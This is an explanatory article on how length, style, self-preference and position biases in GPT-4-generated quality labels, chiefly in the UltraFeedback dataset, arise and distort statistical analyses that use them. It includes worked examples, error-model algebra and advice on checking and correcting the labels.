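# Length, style and self-preference bias in GPT-4 quality labels, and how to analyse data that carry them

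## How GPT-4 quality labels are made and released

A quality label is a score, rank or preference that a language model, called the judge, assigns to an AI system's response and that a dataset includes with the response. GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in March 2023, became the judge for many of the public datasets that researchers use to train and compare chatbots. Newer models have since replaced it. Developers train models on the labels, and researchers use them to rank models, filter data and study what a good response looks like.

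The labels contain errors, as human ratings do. Random errors would be a minor problem in datasets this large, but some of the errors are systematic. A judge may score a response higher because it is long, because it has headings and bullet points, or because the judge itself wrote it. An analyst who treats the scores as measurements of quality inherits these biases, and the file usually has no column that would reveal them. How serious this is depends a good deal on how the labels were made.

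### What a judge does

A program sends the judge model a prompt containing a user's instruction, one or more responses to it and directions for grading, then extracts the verdict from the reply. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) calls this "LLM-as-a-judge" (an LLM is a large language model) and describes two basic formats. In single-answer grading, the judge receives one response and gives it a number. In pairwise comparison, it receives two responses to the same question and either picks the better one or declares a tie.

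The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so comparing 17 models with one another takes 136 comparisons per question, while grading each response separately takes only 17 grades. Single grades are coarser, though, and two responses that differ slightly will often get the same number. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes, so an 8 from one version of GPT-4 may not mean the same as an 8 from the next. Some datasets use a hybrid, in which the judge sees several responses at once and gives each its own number.

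A prompt in either format can also include a correct answer, which helps a lot in grading mathematics. Zheng and colleagues ran 20 judgements on ten maths questions and found that GPT-4, with the ordinary prompt, accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them. The failures fell to 3 when they first had GPT-4 solve each problem alone and then included its solution in the grading prompt. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems, but wrong working in the answers it was grading misled it.

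### Why GPT-4 replaced human raters

Researchers began using GPT-4 to label quality mainly because of cost. Chatbots answer open-ended questions that have no answer key, and older automatic measures, which count the words a response shares with a reference text, work badly on them. The alternative was human raters, who are slow and expensive. The difference shows in the sizes of the datasets. A well-known set of human comparisons from OpenAI's WebGPT project has 19,578 pairs, while UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored in 2023, yields 340,025, according to its paper, *ULTRAFEEDBACK* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024).

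There was also some reason to expect GPT-4 to judge answers well. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences, so its verdicts might resemble human ones, and it could give a reason for each verdict. But the practice became respectable because Zheng and colleagues measured how often GPT-4 agreed with people. They wrote MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from creative writing to coding, and collected answers from six models. They then had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, judge pairs of answers, which gave about 3,000 human votes. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human judge 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans. On Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public vote between two anonymous chatbots, GPT-4 matched the voters' choices 87% of the time.

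Many later projects relied on this "over 80%" result, which leaves out ties. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. Dropping the ties removed more than a third of the comparisons, presumably the closest ones. Zheng and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about every pair twice, with the answers in swapped order, and counted a changed verdict as a tie. The 85% therefore excludes verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. A dataset builder who queries GPT-4 only once per item can't identify and remove those verdicts.

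Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. An analyst whose responses all come from good models should therefore expect agreement closer to 70%. The result is also more than three years old, and comes from the spring 2023 version of GPT-4 judging chatbots that are not strong by today's standards.

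### Four ways a judge can lean

Judge bias means that the label depends on some feature of the response when quality is held fixed, so two equally good responses can get different scores. Longer answers are often better because they cover more of the question, and a judge that scores them higher for that reason is not biased.

Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a judge's tendency to favour longer responses, or occasionally shorter ones. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by padding answers with repeated list items, and all three of their judges preferred the padded answers at least sometimes.

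Style bias is a judge's tendency to give higher scores to some forms of presentation. Markdown headings, bulleted lists, bold type and a confident tone can all raise a score without making the content more correct or useful. Style and length are hard to separate because responses with headings and lists also tend to be long.

Self-preference is a judge's bias towards its own responses. A judge may also favour models from the same family or models trained on its outputs, since their text may resemble its own. Zheng and colleagues, who called this self-enhancement bias, looked for it and concluded that they had too little data to tell whether it was present. Testing for it is difficult because it is hard to rewrite one model's answer in another model's style without changing the answer's quality.

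Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it stands in the prompt. To measure it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave pairs of near-equal answers, and showed each pair to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30% and whichever came second in 5%. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, was consistent in only 24%. Near-equal answers are the hardest case, and the effect should shrink as the gap in quality grows. Position bias is the easiest of the four biases to deal with. If the dataset's builders shuffled the responses, it adds noise but favours no particular model. If they always put the same model first, it becomes a bias for that model, and analysing the scores alone cannot separate that bias from a real difference in quality.

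### Why agreement does not rule out bias

Agreement measures how often the judge and the people match, but not the direction of their mismatches, which is what matters for most analyses.

A judge's rate of agreement with people doesn't show whether it favours longer responses. Suppose people have compared 1,000 pairs of responses, and preferred the longer response in 500 and the shorter in the other 500. One judge makes 75 mistakes in each half. It agrees with people 85% of the time, and the longer response still wins 500 times. A second judge makes 150 mistakes, all on pairs where people preferred the shorter response. It also agrees with people 85% of the time, but the longer response wins 650 times, so a model that simply writes more would look much better than it is.

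A comparison with the human rate is less reassuring than it looks, for a similar reason. When 58 people disagree, a fair part of the disagreement is personal taste, and different tastes partly cancel in a large sample. A single judge that labels a whole dataset applies the same preferences to every item. Collecting ten times as many labels from it makes the average more precise but does not correct for those preferences.

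Human raters have biases too. If they also prefer long answers, a judge with the same preference will agree with them more, so high agreement partly reflects shared bias. This matters a great deal if the analyst wants to know which answer is correct, but hardly at all if the aim is to predict which answer users will pick.

### How UltraFeedback was built

The open-source group OpenBMB released UltraFeedback on 26 September 2023. Cui and colleagues built it in three stages, each of which affected the labels.

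UltraFeedback takes its 63,967 instructions from six public collections. It uses every question in TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and in the training part of FalseQA, which tests whether a model goes along with a false premise. It adds 20,000 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations shared by users, and 10,000 each from Evol-Instruct and UltraChat. The rest come from FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. The mix includes both questions with a definite right answer and requests, such as for a piece of writing, where quality is mostly a matter of judgement. There is little reason to expect the GPT-4 judge to be equally reliable on both.

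To generate responses, Cui and colleagues drew four models at random for each instruction from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from Pythia-12B and Alpaca-7B, which were weak even then, through several sizes of LLaMA2, WizardLM and UltraLM, to Google's Bard, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore scored some of its own responses, on about 15,000 of the instructions if every model had an equal chance. Developers had also trained several of the other models, including Alpaca and Vicuna, on text from OpenAI models, so a good part of the pool may sound somewhat like GPT-4.

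The choice of models was partly a precaution against style bias. Models in the same series tend to write alike, so Cui and colleagues included large and small versions of the same series to try to ensure that each style appeared in both good and bad responses. This is sensible and also helps with later analysis, but it affects only the responses. A judge biased towards bullet points will still be biased towards them, however evenly they are spread across the responses.

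Before each response, the program gave the model a short "principle" on how to behave, drawn at random from a set that suited the source of the instruction. Some principles were general directions to be honest or helpful. Another required the model to finish with a percentage stating its confidence. Two responses to the same instruction may therefore differ in tone or format because of the principle rather than the model, so anyone comparing models on these data should include the principle as a variable.

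GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 responses in two separate ways. In the first, it rated each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a reason for every rating. Each aspect had its own prompt, which described what each rating meant and contained all four responses to an instruction. Cui and colleagues presented the responses together so that GPT-4 would apply one standard to all four. As a result, a response's rating may depend on the other three. A middling answer can get a 4 beside three poor ones and a 3 beside three excellent ones, so ratings are safer to compare within an instruction than across instructions.

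The second way produced the overall score, with GPT-4 seeing one response at a time. It was prompted to act as a teacher, write feedback on the weaknesses of the answer and then give a mark from 1 to 10. The overall score comes from a different prompt and scale than the four ratings, and is not their sum or average. People who use the dataset often miss this, and the response with the best overall score can differ from the one with the best ratings.

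Cui and colleagues found some evidence that the four ratings are better than the overall score. They trained reward models, which learn from preferences to predict a quality score, and tested how well each predicted human choices. Training on the average of the four ratings or on the overall score made little difference on three of four test sets. On the WebGPT comparisons, accuracy was 65.2% with the ratings and 62.0% with the overall score. They suggest that finer questions or joint scoring may explain the gap. An error in the overall scores may also explain it. The error was discovered after the release and may have been in their training data.

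In one example from the paper, a user asked for the "general consensus best time" to take vitamin D. Falcon-40B answered in two sentences and got a 3 for instruction-following. GPT-4's own answer was two short paragraphs and recommended taking the vitamin with a fatty meal. It got a 4, and the stated reason was that it could have given more detail. LLaMA2-70B-Chat wrote a greeting, four numbered points and several warnings, and got a 5. UltraLM-13B wrote three paragraphs and also got a 5. The user had not asked for detail, but the description of the top rating includes the word "comprehensive", so GPT-4 may only have been following its directions. One example cannot show a length bias, but it shows how one could enter a rating that is not explicitly about length. It is also weak evidence against strong self-preference, since GPT-4 rated its own answer below two others.

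### The check against human judgement

Cui and colleagues tested whether people agree with GPT-4 by having three students each compare the same 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time on average, and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time. Guessing would give 33%. The students agreed with one another between 54.7% and 58.1% of the time, about as often as GPT-4 agreed with an individual student.

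These figures roughly agree with the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found when they counted ties, which is the fair comparison. They are much lower than the 85% from MT-bench mostly because that figure leaves out ties.

This is a weak check on the dataset itself, because only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback. The other 300 came from three test sets that Cui and colleagues used to evaluate their models, and they report no separate agreement rate for the 100. A sample of that size would give an agreement rate accurate only to within about ten percentage points either way. They also do not break the disagreements down by length, format or author, so the check provides little evidence about bias. They do acknowledge the risk, and name answer position, response length and "certain styles" as features that a judge might favour.

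### The wrong scores of 10

A few weeks after UltraFeedback's release, Argilla, a company that makes tools for inspecting and labelling data, was preparing the dataset to train a model named Notus. Its staff sorted the responses by overall score and read the ones at the top. Some were plainly bad. When the staff compared the scores with GPT-4's written feedback, they found hundreds of responses with the highest possible score, 10, but highly negative feedback. They later put the number at about 2,000 and reported the problem to the dataset's maintainers.

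Two thousand errors among 255,864 responses is less than 1%, but most users of the dataset were picking the highest-scoring response to each instruction, and a response wrongly scored 10 is almost certain to be selected. If the errors fell on different instructions, they affected about 3% of the selected responses. The errors were also spread unevenly across models. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* noted that responses with the higher overall scores seemed to come from less powerful models. Anyone who compared models by their overall scores would have found some weak ones doing surprisingly well.

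OpenBMB has since corrected the scores in the version it hosts, but the correction does not reach the many copies that other people had already made. An analyst can check a copy in a few minutes by listing the responses with an overall score of 10 and low ratings on the four aspects, then reading the feedback on a handful of them. The error went unnoticed until somebody read the feedback. It reflects a software problem more than a flaw in GPT-4's judgement, since the written feedback was right and the number beside it was wrong.

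### From scores to "chosen" and "rejected"

Many people who use these labels never see a score. Popular training methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so someone has to turn each set of four scored responses into one response marked "chosen" and one marked "rejected". There are several ways to do this.

For Zephyr, an open chatbot from Hugging Face, the developers took the response with the highest overall score of the four to each prompt as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected. In *Why not use the Plackett-Luce Model version of DPO*, a user named MasterGodzilla asked them why they did not train on the full ranking of all four, which would keep more information. Argilla also paired the best response with a random other one, but ranked responses by the average of their four ratings instead of the overall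 score and left out ties. Cui and colleagues used far more pairs for their own reward model. Four responses make six possible pairs, or about 384,000 over the whole dataset, and they used 340,025. Most of the missing pairs are probably ties.

The choice of score makes a large difference. Argilla found that switching to the average rating changed the chosen response in about 30,000 of some 63,000 cases, nearly half. The wrong scores of 10 can account for only about 2,000 of those changes. Ties at the top probably explain some of the rest, since both scales are coarse and a program must break ties somehow. Two datasets called UltraFeedback can therefore differ this often in which response is marked as best, even though they have the same responses and the same judge.

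A pair also doesn't show how close the two scores were. Each score is the average of four whole-number ratings, so the smallest possible win is a quarter point, equivalent to one point on a single aspect. After the conversion, that win looks the same as a win by three full points. Some copies of the data keep the two scores beside the pair, which at least lets an analyst check whether a finding holds when narrow wins are excluded.

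The four aspects disappear as well. *Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, rescored 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the chosen-rejected order in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained to judge safety agreed in 45.2%, slightly below chance. Reward models also make errors, so the pairs on which the general-purpose models disagreed with the labels are not necessarily mislabelled. The safety scorer's low agreement is more informative. None of UltraFeedback's four aspects is safety, so a "chosen" response is not necessarily better in every respect.

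### Other datasets of the same kind

UltraFeedback became a rough template for later work. Nectar, which researchers at Berkeley released in late 2023, contains GPT-4's rankings of seven responses to each prompt. For Tülu 3, in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI kept UltraFeedback's four aspects but used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as the judge. *AIR* (2025) used a modified version of the pipeline, with scores from 0 to 9, to compare ways of collecting the labels.

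UltraFeedback is also the name of a component in distilabel, a tool from Argilla for producing labels of this type. According to Argilla's *UltraFeedback* documentation, the component offers the four original aspects and an "overall-rating" that Argilla wrote itself, which uses a single prompt to get a general assessment. "UltraFeedback scores" on a dataset card could therefore mean any of these ratings, from any judge.

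People also use the labels for purposes other than training. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page arranges the ratings in a grid of 17 models by 63,932 instructions, with the strongest models and the easiest instructions in one corner. About 24% of the grid is filled, because each instruction went to four of the 17 models. This use treats GPT-4's ratings as measurements of each model's ability, including its own.

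### What to look up before using the labels

Six facts about a dataset determine which biases its labels can have and which of those biases an analyst can test for. Dataset cards often give two or three of these facts. The rest may be in the paper or the annotation code, or may not be documented at all.

| What to look up | Why it matters | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Judge version | Versions differ in their biases, and old ones go out of service | GPT-4; Cui and colleagues do not give the version |
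| Prompt | Its wording can itself ask for detail or a certain form | One prompt per aspect, and a separate one for feedback and the overall score |
| Joint or separate scoring | Joint scores depend on the other responses in the prompt | Joint for the four aspects, separate for the overall score |
| Order of responses | A fixed order turns position bias into bias for a model | Cui and colleagues do not report it |
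| Author of each response | Without it nobody can test for self-preference | 17 known models, including the judge; copies in pair format may lack the names |
| Aggregation rule | It can change which response counts as best | Varies from copy to copy: average rating or overall score |

The judge version matters most because it determines whether anyone can reproduce the labels. UltraFeedback's labels almost certainly come from one or both of the two main GPT-4 versions that existed by September 2023, gpt-4-0314 from March and gpt-4-0613 from June.

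Neither gpt-4-0314 nor gpt-4-0613 is still generally available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records that gpt-4-0314 shut down on 26 March 2026. It gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4-0613 and for GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in many datasets from 2024. By November OpenAI had dropped both from its list of models scheduled for shutdown, which is consistent with their having shut down on time. Microsoft, which sold access to the same models through Azure, had planned to retire the two 2023 versions there as early as June 2025. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but few analysts will have the budget for that.

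OpenAI will also shut down the two remaining dated versions of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4.1, on 14 January 2027. An analyst who has labels from one of these models and wants to rerun the judge, for instance with the same responses in a different order or with the padding cut out, has until then to do so.

After that date, the direct experiment is no longer possible, as is already the case for UltraFeedback. Running the same prompts through a current model may well produce better labels, but they would have the new judge's biases and reveal little about the old one's. Researchers are left with the released data and the experiments that others ran while GPT-4 was still available.

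## Which conclusions a biased label can change

A biased judge distorts an analysis only when the feature it rewards varies along with the thing the analyst is studying. If GPT-4 scores long responses half a point too high, this will skew a comparison of a terse model with a wordy one, but not a comparison of two models that write at the same length. A little algebra gives the size of the error.

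### A model of the errors

Treat each score as a sum:

*score = quality + b₁ × feature₁ + b₂ × feature₂ + … + noise*

Quality is what the reference label would record. The features are properties of the response, such as its length, its number of bullet points or whether the judge wrote it. Each b is the number of points the judge adds for one unit of its feature when quality stays the same, so an unbiased judge has a b of zero for every feature. Noise is everything else that affects the score, and it averages zero.

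An analyst then regresses the score on some variable X, such as the prompt a model received or the topic of the question. The slope is the covariance of the score with X, divided by the variance of X. Since the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances, the score splits into its parts:

*slope = [Cov(quality, X) + b₁ Cov(feature₁, X) + b₂ Cov(feature₂, X) + … + Cov(noise, X)] / Var(X)*

The noise term is zero if the noise has nothing to do with X. Each of the other covariances, divided by Var(X), is itself a slope, which leaves:

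*slope of score on X = slope of quality on X + b₁ × slope of feature₁ on X + b₂ × slope of feature₂ on X + …*

The analyst wants only the slope of quality on X, but the estimate equals the whole right-hand side. When X marks which of two groups an item is in, each slope is the difference between the group averages.

When the label is the outcome of a regression, the estimated coefficient equals the true coefficient plus the coefficient from regressing the label's error on the same variables. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) give a general version of this result for labels from language models in *Large Language Models*, and trace it back to work from 1994.

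The extra terms are zero if the judge has no bias, or if the features it rewards are unrelated to X. A judge that adds the same amount to every score raises the average but does not change any slope. Two biases can also cancel, for example length bias and self-preference when the judge's own model writes short responses, but analysts should not rely on this. *AudioJudge* (2025), a test of models that judge recorded speech, found that the judges favoured the longer of two responses that people had rated as ties. This did not help any particular system, so it did not distort the ranking of the systems.

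The model is a simplification. Real scales have a maximum, so a response that already has a 5 cannot gain from its length. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, use a fuller version in which the judge may also exaggerate or understate differences in quality, so that even the estimate of the true slope is too large or too small.

The coefficient b may also be negative. Maia Polo and colleagues compared six judges, including GPT-4.1, with human ratings on two benchmarks. After they adjusted for other features of the text, all six judges scored long responses lower than people did. These are associations in existing data, not experimental results, and the human ratings may themselves reward length. Still, an analyst who assumes that GPT-4 overrated the long responses could correct in the wrong direction.

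### A prompt that only adds words

Suppose a developer adds a line to a chatbot's instructions that makes its answers 0.8 standard deviations longer without changing their quality. If the judge adds 0.3 points for each standard deviation of length, the new line appears to raise quality by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 points.

Real prompts can have large effects of this kind. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that one version of GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 22.9% on a GPT-4-judged benchmark when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be detailed. This was one reason they built a win rate that controls for length. Some of the gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

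A larger test would only have made the false effect look more convincing to the developer. If scores have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between versions has a standard error of 0.14 with 100 answers from each, so an effect of 0.24 falls short of the usual threshold for significance. With 1,000 answers from each, the standard error is 0.045 and the same effect is more than five standard errors from zero. With 10,000, it is 17 standard errors from zero.

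### Random and differential error

Random error is unrelated to anything the analysis compares. It makes individual scores unreliable, but errors above and below the truth offset each other in an average over many responses, and what remains shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. Differential error varies in size or direction with something the analysis compares. Its average within each group settles on a value other than zero, so the estimate converges on the wrong number as the sample grows. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent.

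An error can average zero over the whole dataset and still be differential. In the simplest case, described in *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a model overrates one of two equal-sized groups by δ/2 and underrates the other by δ/2. The overall mean is correct, but the estimated difference between the groups is wrong by δ. More generally, according to *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), a regression with the label as its outcome is unbiased if the errors average zero at every combination of the explanatory variables. Different models make different errors, so the choice of judge affects which coefficients will be wrong, usually without the analyst knowing it.

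High accuracy does not guarantee that the condition holds. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that a model with 95% accuracy can still cause "arbitrary bias" if its errors depend on the variables under study. "Arbitrary" is too strong for yes-or-no labels when each group is a large share of the data. If two groups are the same size and 5% of all labels are wrong, the error in the difference between their shares of good responses is at most ten percentage points. But if one group makes up only 5% of the data, the judge could mislabel every response in it and still be 95% accurate. High overall accuracy is therefore least reassuring for the rare topics and small models in a dataset.

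Ludwig and colleagues also tested how much the choice of labeller matters. They had several OpenAI models, each with a range of prompts, label the policy area of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and then related the labels to facts about each bill's sponsor. In a second test, they labelled financial headlines as good or bad news and related the labels to stock returns. The size, significance and even sign of the coefficients depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. When two estimates conflict, at most one can be right, and researchers cannot tell which from the labels alone.

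Uncorrected labels can still be useful. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, had three recent models classify 4,271 reports of protests and similar events, then regressed the event type on year and region. The coefficients typically differed from those based on a full set of human labels by 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points, depending on the model. With only 450 human labels, the difference was 5.2 points. Biased labels for a whole dataset can therefore give more accurate estimates than unbiased labels for a small sample, at least until the sample grows. An error of four points is tolerable for an analyst looking for an effect of 20 points, but too large for one looking for an effect of three.

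Consistency checks, like agreement with people, can miss a differential error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) built a length bias into simulated ratings of short written requests, and none of the standard checks detected it. The bias made the ratings look more reliable, because the judge rewarded length consistently and this consistency was counted as signal.

Adding judges helps only to the extent that their errors differ. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out that judges often share a bias toward long or well-formatted text, and when they do, their average score has the same bias.

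### Scores that come from one prompt

Standard errors can be wrong even when the labels are unbiased. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 give aspect ratings to four responses at once, so whatever made it strict or lenient on that occasion affected all four, and each rating may also have influenced the next. The errors in the four ratings are therefore correlated, but ordinary regression software treats them as independent.

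Li and Ding measured both effects in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026). They had three AI judges accept or reject the same 30 research proposals 200 times, in a new random order each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals right after a rejection and 66.6% right after an acceptance. Strictness also varied from batch to batch. In a batch one standard deviation more lenient than average, the odds of acceptance were about double for Gemini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and about triple for GPT-5.4-mini. UltraFeedback's task is different, with four responses rated on a five-point scale, so these effect sizes will not carry over, but there is no reason to think the effects are absent.

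The effect of correlated rating errors depends on the comparison. In an invented example, the errors of the four ratings in a prompt have a correlation of 0.2. When topics are compared, all four responses share a topic, so the variance of their average is 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times what software calculates if it treats the ratings as independent. The true standard error is then about 26% larger than the reported one. When two models are compared within the same prompt, shared leniency cancels out and the true standard error is smaller than the reported one. If the judge instead rates one response higher because the other is poor, the errors are negatively correlated and the reported standard error for the within-prompt comparison is too small.

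An analyst can deal with all of these cases by clustering the standard errors by instruction or resampling whole instructions in a bootstrap. This matters even more for preference pairs, because one response can appear in three of UltraFeedback's pairs. The pairs therefore contain much less independent information than the same number of pairs with no shared responses.

Clustering corrects the standard error but not the estimate. Randomly assigning models to instructions helps with the estimate, because each model is then compared with roughly the same mix of other models. The mix still differs slightly because no model is compared with itself. The best model is always compared with a slightly weaker group than the worst model is, so a judge that grades by contrast will slightly exaggerate the gap between them. Li and Ding also found that averaging yes-or-no verdicts can misstate the difference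 between two groups, however many batches the judge scores, because a given change in strictness moves the acceptance rate more when that rate is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%.

*Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (2026) compared scoring responses one at a time with scoring them together in a shared prompt, using several collections of responses. The shared prompt improved the choice of the best response in some collections and worsened it in others, so scoring responses one at a time is not always better.

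### Keeping only the best responses

Many people use the scores to filter. In a second invented example, score and length correlate at 0.3 across a dataset, and a developer keeps the top 10% of responses by score. If the two are jointly normal, the average score of the kept responses is 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and their average length is 0.3 × 1.755, or about 0.53 standard deviations above the mean. A stricter filter raises average length further, to 0.80 standard deviations above the mean if the developer keeps only the top 1%. Picking the best of four independent responses, which resembles what most users of UltraFeedback do, raises it by 0.31 standard deviations.

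This happens whatever the reason for the correlation. If long responses really are better, the filter should keep more of them. Even if the whole correlation is judge bias, the kept responses' average quality advantage over the full dataset is only about 5% smaller than it would be with an unbiased judge. But the filter does change the mix of lengths, so a model trained on the kept responses will see mostly long examples.

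Response lengths have a long right tail, so the normal approximation works better with the logarithm of length. Comparing the average length before and after the filter is an easy alternative to the formula. Making the same comparison for the share of bullet points, or of responses from the judge's own model family, takes a minute more.

### The score as a predictor

An analyst may instead use the GPT-4 score as the predictor, as a measure of quality, to estimate whether better answers make users more satisfied. Even random error in the score then biases the estimated slope. In a third invented example, one point of quality adds 0.50 points of satisfaction, quality has a variance of 1, and the noise in the score has a variance of 0.5. The estimated slope is the true slope times the share of the score's variance that comes from quality, which is 0.50 × 1 / 1.5, or about 0.33. The noise spreads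 the scores out without changing satisfaction, which flattens the fitted line.

Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) show the same thing in a simulation in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*. Random error cut an estimated slope from 0.49 to 0.29, but adding one point to every value of the predictor left it at 0.49.

Reducing the noise per response fixes this, but adding responses does not, because each new one is equally noisy. Averaging several scores of each response reduces the noise only if their errors are independent, and *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) sets the same condition for methods based on repeated measurement. A second score from the same judge would repeat any length bias. In *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024) showed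 that when the labelling error is fairly small, the ordinary confidence interval has about the right width but is centred in the wrong place, so the output looks normal. They reanalysed a study that used an accurate classifier to identify remote work in job advertisements. In regressions of pay on remote work, most of the uncorrected estimates fell outside the corrected confidence intervals.

A biased score can create a relationship where none exists, although researchers sometimes argue that noise only makes a finding conservative. Suppose the numbers from the third example stay the same, but the outcome is reading time, which depends on length and not on quality. Each standard deviation of length adds half a minute of reading time and 0.3 points to the judge's score, and length and quality are unrelated. Regressing reading time on the judge's score would then give 0.09 minutes of extra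 reading per point of "quality", when the true figure is zero.

### What length stands for

The error model assumes that the analyst can separate quality from the features that bias the judge. This is hard with length, because some of the extra words in a longer answer may improve it. Length can contribute to quality, act as a confounder or cause only judge error, and controlling for it has a different effect in each case.

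For the developer's prompt that only added words, the raw difference of 0.24 is entirely judge error. A regression that also includes length correctly gives a difference of zero.

Suppose instead that some of the added words are useful, and each standard deviation of length brings content worth 0.2 points, so the prompt really improves the answers by 0.16 points. The judge's length bias adds another 0.24, so the raw difference of 0.40 overstates the improvement. Controlling for length again gives zero, because it removes the real improvement along with the bias.

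Length is a confounder when it affects both quality and the feature under study. An analyst might ask whether responses with a caveat are better. Longer responses have more room for a caveat and are also more likely to be complete, so caveats will correlate with quality even if they contribute nothing to it. Controlling for length removes that correlation along with the judge's length bias. It works less well for a feature such as a worked example, which takes up a good part of the response. Because the example makes the response longer, controlling for length also removes some of the example's benefit.

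We cannot tell from the scores which case applies. A judge that gives longer responses 0.2 points they deserve and 0.3 they don't produces the same data as an unbiased judge of responses whose extra length is worth 0.5. *VoirDire* (2026) similarly proves that the scores from a panel of judges are not enough to identify which shared pattern is quality and which is a superficial feature. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues assume that quality is the strongest shared pattern. That is plausible when the responses differ a lot in quality, but doubtful when they are all fairly good and differ mainly in length.

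Experiments suggest that judges often respond to both content and length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on padded and truncated answers. Three favoured the padded version, and the same three picked the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work that concluded long responses win mainly because they contain more information.

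Whether a label is biased depends partly on what quality means. A judge whose directions ask for detail, as UltraFeedback's do, is right by that standard to reward it, but an analyst who values brevity will find the scores biased. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulated a similar problem, in which researchers label events using an incomplete definition. The regression remained biased even as the model's error in applying that definition approached zero. An analyst should therefore decide whether extra detail counts as quality before estimating anything.

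If the answer is unclear, it makes sense to report the result both with and without the control. If a change makes responses longer, its true effect lies between the two figures, as long as the judge does not underrate length and the added length does no harm. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) notes that adjusting for length requires both long and short responses from every model. If a model never gives short responses, its length-controlled score is an extrapolation.

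### Common uses and their threats

| Use of the scores | Biases most likely to matter | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Self-preference, length, style | Each model has its own habits, and one may be the judge |
| Comparing prompts for one model | Length, style | Prompts change the form of an answer; the author stays the same |
| Comparing topics | Length, uneven strictness | Usual length and the judge's competence both vary by topic |
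| Regressing on text features | Bias towards the feature itself | The judge's reward goes straight into the slope |
| Filtering data | Length, style, self-preference | The filter selects on the errors as well as the quality |
| Predicting an outcome from the score | Noise, and any bias related to the outcome | Noise flattens the slope; bias can raise or lower it |

Model rankings are the most common use of quality labels and among the conclusions most vulnerable to bias in them. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared open models with versions of them that had extra medical training, using another model as the judge. The medical version of EuroLLM-22B won 59.0% of all comparisons but only 45.5% of those in which the two answers were of similar length, which would reverse the conclusion. For Apertus-8B, the medical version's win rate fell from 75.3% to 59.5%, so the conclusion held but the margin shrank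 by more than half. Matching on length, like controlling for it, can also remove differences in useful content, which may account for part of the lost advantage.

Self-preference is less likely to distort comparisons between topics in UltraFeedback, because the models were drawn at random and GPT-4's own responses make up about the same share of each topic. But GPT-4 was prone to accept wrong answers in mathematics, so a high average rating there may reflect lenient grading. GPT-4 also rated the four responses to each prompt together, so each rating is partly relative to the other three, which can hide real differences between an easy topic and a hard one.

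Label bias affects regressions on text features most. If X is the number of bullet points, regressing the bullet count on X gives a slope of exactly 1, so the judge's whole reward for bullet points is added to the estimate. A finding that "responses with lists are better" may therefore reflect GPT-4's preference for lists. No choice of control variables can fix this, because controlling for bullet points would also remove the effect the analyst is studying.

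## Measuring whether the labels reward length

Length is the easiest feature of a response to count, so most checks for judge bias start with it. The aim is to estimate the length coefficient in the error model, which is the number of points the judge adds when a response gets longer but no better.

### The correlation between score and length

Correlating the scores with word counts is a first step, but it can't establish whether the judge rewards length. A positive correlation could mean that it does, that longer answers contain more of what the user wanted, or that the stronger models in the pool write more. A correlation near zero doesn't rule out a reward for length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that small, weak models sometimes repeat themselves until they hit the length limit. UltraFeedback's pool includes small models, and a few thousand long, terrible responses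 could offset a reward for length in the rest of the data.

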